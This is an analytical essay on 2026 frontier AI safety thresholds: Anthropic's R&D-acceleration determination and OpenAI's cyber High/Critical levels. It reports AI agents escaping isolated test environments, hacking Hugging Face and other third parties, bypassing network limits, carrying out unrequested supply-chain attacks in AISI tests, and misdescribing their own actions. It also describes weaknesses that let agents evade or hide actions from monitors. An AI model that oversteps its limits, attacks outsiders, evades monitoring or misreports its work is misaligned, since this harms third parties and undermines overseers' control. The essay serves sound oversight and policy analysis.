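The policy states that doubling the pace of progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity, because researchers are only one input. They also need computing power for their experiments, so a team that writes code twice as fast may spend longer waiting for an available machine.

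A common simplification in economics shows the size of the difference. Let the pace of progress be

pace = L^a × C^(1 − a)

where L is the amount of effective research labour, C is the computing power for experiments, and a, between 0 and 1, says how much labour matters. With a = 0.5 and no extra computing power, doubling every researcher's output multiplies the pace by 2^0.5, or 1.41. To double the pace, researchers would have to become four times as productive. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, but as long as computing power matters at all, doubled productivity gives less than doubled progress.

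The pace can also double while productivity stays flat, if the company hires enough people and buys enough chips. Without the condition about AI's share, that extra spending alone would trigger a threshold meant for self-improvement.

### What the indicators can show

The slope of the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, is the only public indicator that measures the pace of progress directly. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

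The threshold of 2 lies well inside that interval. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is roughly two in five. So even if everyone agreed to use this index, it couldn't settle whether the ratio is above the threshold.

The comparison also requires each point on the AECI to represent the same amount of progress. Lewis's objection to judging the size of advances from a chart mostly does not affect fixed thresholds, but it applies fully to a threshold on speed. If points near the top of the index are easier to gain than points lower down, the line steepens even though research has not sped up.

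Infobae reports further limitations that METR identified. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. But the estimate may soon be too low if automating more of the research speeds up progress further.

On METR's central estimates, Anthropic's current pace of progress is slightly short of double its past pace, and clearly short of double what its pace would be now without AI. The policy refers to both baselines. METR puts the current pace at 1.9 times the old one and attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. AI then accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so without it Anthropic would be progressing at 1.18 times its old pace. Compared with that baseline, AI multiplies the pace by 1.9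 / 1.18, or about 1.6.

Outsiders can't repeat the calculation, because it depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR explains that its own figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone who looks only at the public models can still argue that there was one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. METR's chart of task lengths also relies on public models, so it leaves out the unreleased ones too.

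Task-based tests mostly help show whether a model could replace the research staff. A model that fails at ordinary research tasks can't. But Anthropic's best tests of this sort had saturated by the summer of 2026, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Once models pass nearly all of the tests, the results can no longer rule out replacement. The tests were never hard enough to prove it either, because a model may pass every well-defined exercise and still be poor at deciding which experiment to run.

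In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with access to the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported half that multiple with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity gains aren't the same as gains for the whole company.

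The formula above suggests that these numbers fit the rest of the evidence badly. If labour had become 12 times as productive while the pace of progress only doubled, a would have to be about 0.28, so labour would contribute little to progress and computing power would contribute most of it. That isn't impossible, but a simpler explanation is that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up, as the developers in METR's trial of early 2025 did.

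More careful surveys give smaller estimates. AI users surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had changed the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any subgroup, perhaps because they had that earlier trial in mind. Surveys like this are quick to run and probably show the direction of change, but they can't establish whether a company's progress has sped up by more than a factor of 2.

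Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a main author of METR's time-horizon study, applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and that the code is no wordier. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion. His estimate is also of productivity, which the policy expressly distinguishes from pace.

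In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which sorts the company's AI research by how much of it AI performs. The scale comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, or "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but Claude had full autonomy in none of it.

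The share of work that Claude leads does not directly measure how much AI speeds up research. If that 26 percent took no time and everything else went on at its old pace, the company would finish its research 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed in this way, Claude would have to lead half of the work. AI also speeds up tasks it doesn't lead, and people spend time supervising the tasks it does lead, but the index measures neither effect.

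Anthropic builds the index from Slack messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that AI systems help evaluate the work of AI systems. Still, the index may give earlier warning than any benchmark, because it describes current research, before the resulting models exist. A rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is hard to dismiss as noise, though nobody knows what number should cause concern.

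### From "less than a factor of 2" to a crossing

Anthropic's assessments drew criticism before the pace became an issue. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could automate all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it didn't apply to the newer Mythos Preview.

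The next report, published on 14 August, kept the risk from automated research at "low", though rud.is read it as noticeably less confident. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe that AI had doubled its pace. Anthropic's leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". The company was fairly confident that the speed-up of 2025 had other causes, but believed that its models had since become a key factor in keeping progress fast.

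METR staff were already working inside the company by then. From 12 August to 29 October they examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, computing budgets, staff numbers and Anthropic's spending on running agents. They interviewed about 15 key people and met frequently with two of the Anthropic researchers who knew most about the subject. METR concluded, in what it calls a subjective judgement, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

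The pace was about right for the doubling in the policy's conditions. AI's contribution looked substantial, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the pace, but other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. As for further acceleration, METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

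Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything not already public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it reported that they did. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that the published case for a doubling consists mostly of the AECI, whose interval includes both 1.5 and 2.8.

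METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day, 5 November. It reviews the August report with access to the private version. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its "early warning threshold" by then. METR calculated that figures in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97.

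Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with a factor of 1.97, which is less than 2. But nobody can measure research progress to within 2 percent, and a reader of the public version would hardly have guessed that the company was so close to the threshold. METR said publicly that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still leaned towards the view that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July. At least one METR researcher, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic had crossed it by November.

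Meanwhile, Anthropic was revising its prospectus. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph. A table shows the order of events most clearly.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on acceleration or the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's Risk Report | Acceleration below a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Original prospectus | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
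| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic had in the past failed to notice one until afterwards; it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Progress about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | A crossing by 15 July is plausible |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
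| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two rows are consistent with each other. Anthropic wrote in the system card that Mythos 5.2 didn't seem close to replacing its research staff, but a company-wide trend can meet a threshold even if one model doesn't. Anthropic also said explicitly in the filing that it had not relied on its observations of current models.

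Oddly, the news came out in a securities filing. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company can be sued over a misleading prospectus but not over a vague entry in a voluntary safety policy, so the duty to investors may have done more to prompt disclosure here than the safety framework did.

### What Anthropic has to do, and what it has done

The policy attaches a plan to the threshold. Under this plan, Anthropic would record all critical development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. It calls this "eyes on everything". Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' alignment, partly by studying their internal workings. It aims to become better at finding jailbreaks in its own safeguards than all the participants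 in its bug-bounty programmes together, and to describe its progress in Risk Reports that outsiders review.

None of these measures is a pause. The policy also makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic had made good progress on some of the plan before the threshold was crossed. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached its jailbreak goal on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with bug bounties run between April and September. This is a real achievement but rather peripheral to this threshold, because the goal concerned safeguards that protect the public from malicious customers seeking chemical or biological weapons. A research programme inside the company could run out of control without any jailbreak.

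In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to Mint, every action first passed through an automated monitor, which blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sent about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to human reviewers. This oversight depends almost entirely on the automated monitors, and a METR researcher had got past an earlier set of them with modest effort.

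Anthropic's biggest sacrifice since the determination has been to delay its next frontier model, a step that isn't part of the policy's plan. Later in November its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out principles for legislation and the voluntary steps the company is taking towards them. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports the main steps. Anthropic moved the start of the model's pre-training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It was transferring more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and had built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

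Six weeks is a long time in a market where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would lose about 11 weeks of progress at the old rate if it stopped completely for that long. But smaller-scale research is continuing, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, and the models Anthropic has already trained can presumably still help with it. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

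To address the feedback loop directly, Anthropic is trying out a 14-day restriction on using each new model that improves AI capability for further capability research. The restriction starts when training ends, but safety work with the model can begin as soon as the company approves it for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Models 2 to 4 finished training roughly four to six weeks apart, so a two-week restriction would keep researchers from using the newest model for a third to a half of the time before its successor arrives. With a 60-day wait for each model, they would always be using a model at least one generation old. The legal wait might apply to fewer models, though, since it would cover only large jumps in ability.

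Anthropic still hasn't published its own account of the crossing. On 5 November McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress inside the company and where it stood against its policy. In the filing five days later, Anthropic added that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that further reports would follow. Amodei's essay covers the new safety measures, but the promised analysis of the pace doesn't appear to have come out by the end of November.

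### Late evidence and a company that judges itself

Anthropic admits in its filing that much of the evidence is "derived from lagging indicators". Researchers have to think of an idea, test it and use it in a training run before there is a model to score. A bend in the AECI trend line therefore reflects research that sped up months earlier. Outside review adds to the delay. METR published its judgement about the models of 15 July on 5 November, 113 days later. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made about seven months' worth of ordinary progress in that time.

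A warning about accelerating research therefore has to rely on forecasts, and Anthropic was right to include "or expect" in its policy. If it had waited until the lower end of a confidence interval for the speedup passed 2, the warning might have come a year late.

Forecasts have a poor record here, however. METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Both forecasts were too low, which is a reason to declare the threshold met early. They also show that well-informed people can reach very different numbers from similar facts, so a determination that depends on a forecast is only as good as the forecast. Outsiders can't inspect the forecast in this case, because Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it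 expects from them or when, and its redactions kept METR from describing forecasts for future models, among other things.

The finding ought to worry regulators, but it is also good news for Anthropic's shareholders. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, interprets the company's prospectus as presenting "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, as the core of its business plan. Anthropic announced the finding weeks before a listing, and the announcement would read much the same whether the motive was candour, salesmanship or legal caution.

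External checks existed but were mostly optional. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight powers at Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the August report, but thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not. METR investigated because Anthropic invited it to. Without that investigation, the public would know only that the acceleration in July was "less than a factor of 2".

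Anthropic declared the threshold met when the evidence would have let it hold out for months longer, but the declaration committed it to little. Under the 2023 policy, crossing the threshold without adequate safeguards would have meant stopping work, which would have given the company a strong reason to dispute whether a measurement of 1.97 met a threshold of 2. Under the 2026 policy, the declaration led to a list of plans, some of them already finished. Weak consequences probably make companies measure more honestly, which makes the threshold more useful as an early warning but doesn't make it a substitute for a limit. If lawmakers ever attach a mandatory delay to this threshold, they should expect much fiercer arguments about baselines, and they shouldn't leave the company to settle them.

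Somebody outside the company would then need to decide whether the threshold has been met, with the kind of access METR had and the right to publish a verdict. That needn't reveal trade secrets. A competitor would learn very little about how to speed up research from a statement that Anthropic expects, say, a speedup by a factor of 2 to 4 by the following summer.

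## OpenAI's cyber thresholds and the incidents of 2026

Outsiders can judge a model's skill at cyber attacks more easily than the pace of AI research, because a tester can set up a network of computers and see whether the model breaks into it. AI agents have already broken into other people's systems, and cybersecurity is the field in which OpenAI placed a model above its highest threshold and then released it with restrictions. OpenAI paused or delayed work several times in the second half of 2026. Its capability thresholds explain some of those decisions, but fewer than one might expect.

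### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit cyber attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model with suitable tools reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits, of every severity, "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

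| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI fears | Far more attacks of familiar kinds | A new kind of threat with no ready precedent, such as one person hacking military or industrial systems |
| What OpenAI requires | Secure model weights, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Safeguards during development as well, and a halt to development until OpenAI has specified standards strict enough for this level |

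The line between the two levels is blurry. In its late-2025 post *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI explained that High includes models that can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in "well-defended systems". That is close to "hardened", so the levels differ in how many systems a model can exploit, how severe the flaws are and whether a person helps. No score can settle how many systems count as "many", so OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, makes a judgement based on all the evidence. The company's leaders can accept or reject its advice.

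The required safeguards are also hard to determine. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High standard "super vague" because it doesn't make clear how much assurance would be enough.

A model reaches Google DeepMind's cyber threshold when its help with high-impact attacks adds enough expected harm at a severe scale. Defining the threshold by harm is closer to what people care about, and in principle it accounts for defences, since the same model adds less harm where people patch software quickly. But tests can't measure added harm directly, so someone must first guess how many attackers there are and what they want. Under OpenAI's definition, whoever sets the threshold makes those guesses, so testers can concentrate on what the model does.

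A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, uses wording closer to Google's. It describes the risk of "cyber offense" as enabling large-scale attacks, for instance by significantly lowering the barriers for attackers or raising their potential impact.

Anthropic's 2026 policy, which dropped the promise to pause, has no cyber threshold. Anthropic can still restrict a model that is good at hacking, but the policy doesn't specify a level of skill at which it must do so.

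### Tests of hacking itself

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures an 80% time horizon for hacking tasks. AISI first estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months, and later cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon grows almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second.

AISI also built a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts, and later in six of ten. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time, even if neither the model nor the test had changed. The fact that the model finished at all is more informative, because a model without the ability could not complete 32 steps by luck.

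Small gains in reliability at each step greatly increase a model's chance of completing a long attack. If an attack had about 32 steps, each with the same independent chance of success, a model that was 90 percent reliable per step would complete about one attempt in 30. It would need about 96 percent reliability to complete three in ten, and about 98 percent to complete six in ten. These figures are rough, since real attackers can retry a failed step, but they illustrate how complete break-ins could go from rare to routine between two rounds of tests.

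Tests like these are better evidence of cyber risk than METR's general time horizon, because they don't require inferring hacking skill from skill at ordinary software, an inference that can fail badly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. METR's time horizon for the newer model was only 20 percent longer. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and testers may have got better at drawing out the newer model's skills. Still, the jump in capture-the-flag scores was an obvious reason to tighten cyber safeguards that autumn, and somebody watching only the time horizon would have missed it.

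AISI's network has no active defenders, the people and software that watch for intruders and remove them. If defenders had a 5 percent chance of noticing each step and could respond at once, only about one attack in five would get through 32 steps undetected. A model that completes six in ten attempts on the undefended network would then complete little more than one in ten. An attack that trips alarms also gives the victim information that makes the next attempt harder.

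That is a good reason not to treat six in ten as the success rate against a bank. But many small organisations have nobody watching their networks, and for them the simulation may be fairly realistic.

### From High to Critical in seven months

After the jump in the capture-the-flag score, OpenAI decided to plan and test as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High, without claiming to have proved that the model had reached that threshold.

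OpenAI's next step was also precautionary. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert opinion. OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused any internal work on the model where the stricter controls were not yet met.

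By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to declare Astra Critical. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. Since the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and with far less output. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into complete attacks on each.

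Construct validity is unusually good here because the experts tested almost exactly the skill that the definition describes. But the published evidence covers only one browser and one operating system, and the definition requires "many" systems. OpenAI either had more evidence than it published or decided not to wait for it. Not waiting would have been sensible, because browsers and operating systems run on most of the world's computers.

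OpenAI's High and Critical designations came about seven months apart. If AISI's later estimate of the doubling time held over that period, cyber time horizons grew slightly less than threefold. That interval left OpenAI little time to design safeguards for Critical, a level it had described as qualitatively new.

In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra by the old definitions.

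Because of the order of announcements, the framework's strictest clause also never had to take full effect. That clause halts development at Critical until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards. Between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical, slowed some work and continued the rest under tighter rules. When it declared the threshold crossed, it announced on the same day that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. This is defensible, since under the framework OpenAI is also supposed to start on safeguards before a formal finding, and waiting would not have made anyone safer. But OpenAI itself decided both when the clause applied and when it had satisfied it.

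Fast Company Middle East reports that the general version of Astra refuses advanced tasks such as exploit discovery. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to the stronger features and planned to add more defenders later. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, a user who tried ten would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses automated filters and stricter limits on accounts it considers risky.

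OpenAI warned that these safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but in the interface for software developers, the task stops.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

While OpenAI was assessing how criminals might use Astra, it was also dealing with attacks its own agents had carried out without any criminal involved. During the July test that ended in the attack on Hugging Face, agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them and reached the open internet. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

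METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, though no person had told them to attack anyone. Their main purpose seemed to be to work out how the test was scored, and METR did not think it was to steal the answers.

The way OpenAI ran the test contributed to the danger. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, to find out what an attacker could get it to do. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that the agents in July ran without the usual guardrails because OpenAI expected the isolated environment to contain them. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack.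 If so, those products were safer than the system it was testing. Developers can't avoid this problem by testing models with all their safeguards on, because those tests wouldn't show what someone who stole the weights could do. They have to make the test environment at least as secure as anything they release.

OpenAI had partly anticipated such an event in its framework. In the entry for High, it warns that a model able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. But the company's monitoring concentrated on internal coding agents and the most important training runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that this monitoring did not cover all uses of models with tools.

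More cases came out over the following months. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists break-ins by OpenAI's agents at a German coding forum, a service that distributes Ruby software, and Australia's Medicare system. Agents had also targeted websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI found more than 50 cases in which agents had posted users' images to photo-sharing sites.

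Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents, in which its models breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, some as early as April. The incidents at both companies suggest that capable agents are generally difficult to contain, although we can't infer from a voluntary disclosure how often developers that disclose nothing have had the same problem.

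These incidents show that agents OpenAI had not placed at Critical could ignore the boundaries of a task and attack third parties. But none of them comes near what OpenAI defines as severe harm, so they don't show that the Critical threshold was too high for the catastrophes it is meant to prevent.

### What set off the pauses

OpenAI's main decisions to slow down can be matched with the reasons it gave.

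| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| July: stop model runs in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 7 August: pause work on Astra that lacks stricter controls | The finding that Critical could not be ruled out |
| By 18 August: pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release | The attack and the Astra finding, according to OpenAI |
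| Until 28 August: hold back the largest planned training run of this kind | The same two reasons |
| September: pause training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | An agent's escape onto the internet |
| September: cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's behaviour in safety tests |

Only the pause of 7 August followed from a capability finding alone. The cause of the two-week pause is disputed. Fortune presents it as a response to the July attack, while OpenAI stressed to Axios that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. The dates make the attack the likelier cause. On 18 August OpenAI described the two weeks in the past tense. If they were over by then, they began no later than 4 August, and OpenAI did not reach its conclusion about Astra until 6 August. Early results may have worried people before that, but the formal finding can't have started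 the pause. The finding could well have prolonged the hold on the largest run, which lasted until 28 August.

The September pause was unrelated to crossing a threshold. On 20 September an agent in training got around the limits on its network access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the company took roughly another two and a half hours to stop the training run. Under a rule OpenAI set in August for the most urgent alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this was such an alert, OpenAI stopped the run about two hours late.

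GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a decision based on behaviour. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at describing what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model didn't meet the company's bar.

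Jain also explained why this is hard to fix. OpenAI had been trying to make its models less "lazy", so that they would not give up on difficult tasks. The persistence that makes a model more useful when it runs into a bug also makes it more dangerous when a security rule is in its way, and training can easily reward persistence in both cases.

A capability threshold could not have stopped this release, because Critical is the highest level on OpenAI's scale and the company had already decided that it could release a model at that level with the right safeguards. Once GPT-6 Astra was on the market, there was no higher threshold for a more capable successor to reach, so only a test of the successor's behavior could block its release.

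### Ability as a precondition

Defenders of capability thresholds can answer that all of this behaviour mattered only because the models were capable. A weak model with the same disregard for rules would have stayed inside its test environment, and nobody would have paused anything. This is correct, and OpenAI's practice reflects it. The company decides how closely to monitor a model partly by its capability. After July, it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Astra it extended this to every use with tools. OpenAI also demands better behaviour from more capable models. A tendency to overstep in one task out of a hundred might be tolerable in a model that can do little harm, but unacceptable in one that can take over a browser.

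But the ability needed for a break-in depends on the strength of the barrier. OpenAI defined Critical by what a model can do to hardened targets, whereas the agent in September got limited internet access through a configuration error, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. When OpenAI later sent agents to search its training environments for weaknesses, they found flaws in almost every remaining service with some connection to the internet. Such incidents still require some ability, but the level required was well below Critical, the threshold OpenAI was watching most closely. A developer can't know that level without also testing its own containment.

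AISI's test of Astra clarifies the relation between ability and propensity. The Next Web reported in September, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, that AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber filters and gave a pre-release Astra assignments in a simulation. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they trust) on targets outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs.

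A completed attack requires the model to try and then to succeed:

share of runs with a completed attack = share in which the model tries × its success rate when it tries

Astra's result is 4.6 times Sol's, which could mean that Astra tried 4.6 times as often with the same success rate, or that it tried equally often and was 4.6 times as likely to succeed. Astra could even have been more restrained than Sol and still done more damage. For example, the completed shares would match AISI's findings if Sol tried in 56 percent of runs and succeeded in 11 percent of those attempts, while Astra tried in 40 percent and succeeded in 73 percent.

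OpenAI's own tests suggest that Astra is more restrained than Sol. The company gave both models the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which the July attack began, and set up tempting targets outside the assignment. Sol went after those targets in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. (Fast Company Middle East gives 48.2 percent for Sol in the version that OpenAI reported at launch.) These figures include failed attempts, so a model can't get a lower score just because it lacks the skill to succeed. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* accordingly describes Astra as better aligned than Sol.

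The two sets of results can both be right, but OpenAI's zero doesn't mean that Astra avoids attacks in every setting. Astra completed the attack in 29.2 percent of runs in AISI's simulation, so it must have attempted it in at least that many. OpenAI designed its test around the July attack and had trained Astra especially to respect security limits, so the model may have learned to respect them in situations that resemble that attack. AISI also tested a pre-release version, which might have differed from the one OpenAI tested.

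A result of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model behaves well in all of 300 tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean tests. Even at that rate, if 1,200 agents run at once, there is a 70 percent chance that at least one of them misbehaves. The agents in July could also write to one another, so a single bad decision might spread.

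A developer that wants to measure danger should therefore report separately how often a model tries and how often it succeeds when it does. Training and instructions can change how often it tries, and probably make that rate vary between settings. Capability thresholds capture the success rate, which sets an upper limit on how often attempts turn into harm.

### Since October

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, with no live internet access. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. Meanwhile, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed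 all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its second model at the Critical level and one built for hacking. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Only selected customers who do authorised security work can use the model.

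These numbers support the earlier judgement about Astra, since they are evidence that models of this generation can find many flaws. They also show why Critical ability is valuable to defenders. OpenAI sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs, and Mozilla has begun to release fixes for Firefox. The benefit depends on repairs reaching users before attackers find the same flaws, and repairs can be slow to arrive. While searching its own systems, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in the source code in February without realising it was a security problem. They released no new version at the time, so users kept running the flawed one for months.

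The larger change may be in how OpenAI decides whether to continue training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. By 18 November OpenAI required a safety review of both the model and its safeguards at each stage, from training to internal use to public release.

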